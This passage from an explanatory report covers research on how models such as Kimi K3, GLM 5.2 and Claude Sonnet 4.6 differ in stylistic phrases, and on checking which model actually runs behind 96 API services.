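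Kimi K3's style also gave a different impression from its name. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of its replies to questions that rewarded lying. Kimi K3 used them in 11%, whether or not the prompt told it that it was Claude. GLM 5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, went from 12% to 42% when told that it was Claude. It also began writing "I appreciate" in 61% of replies, compared with only 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM seems to have learned a caricature of Claude's style that it uses when told that it is Claude.

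The researchers picked these phrases by hand for one unusual type of question, so the counts do not prove that Kimi K3 writes unlike Claude in general. Desai and colleagues' observers read stories, news and opinion pieces, and they found Claude-like traits in its prose. A model can resemble Claude in one kind of text and differ clearly from it in another, and neither result establishes which model's output Kimi K3 was trained on.

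The behaviour of the model behind a service is better evidence of its identity than its name. Parikh used one-word answers to check 96 services without relying on the models to identify themselves. The answers matched the advertised model for 92 of them. Of the other four, one was running a substitute, a difference in reasoning settings could explain the mismatch in another, and two remained unresolved.
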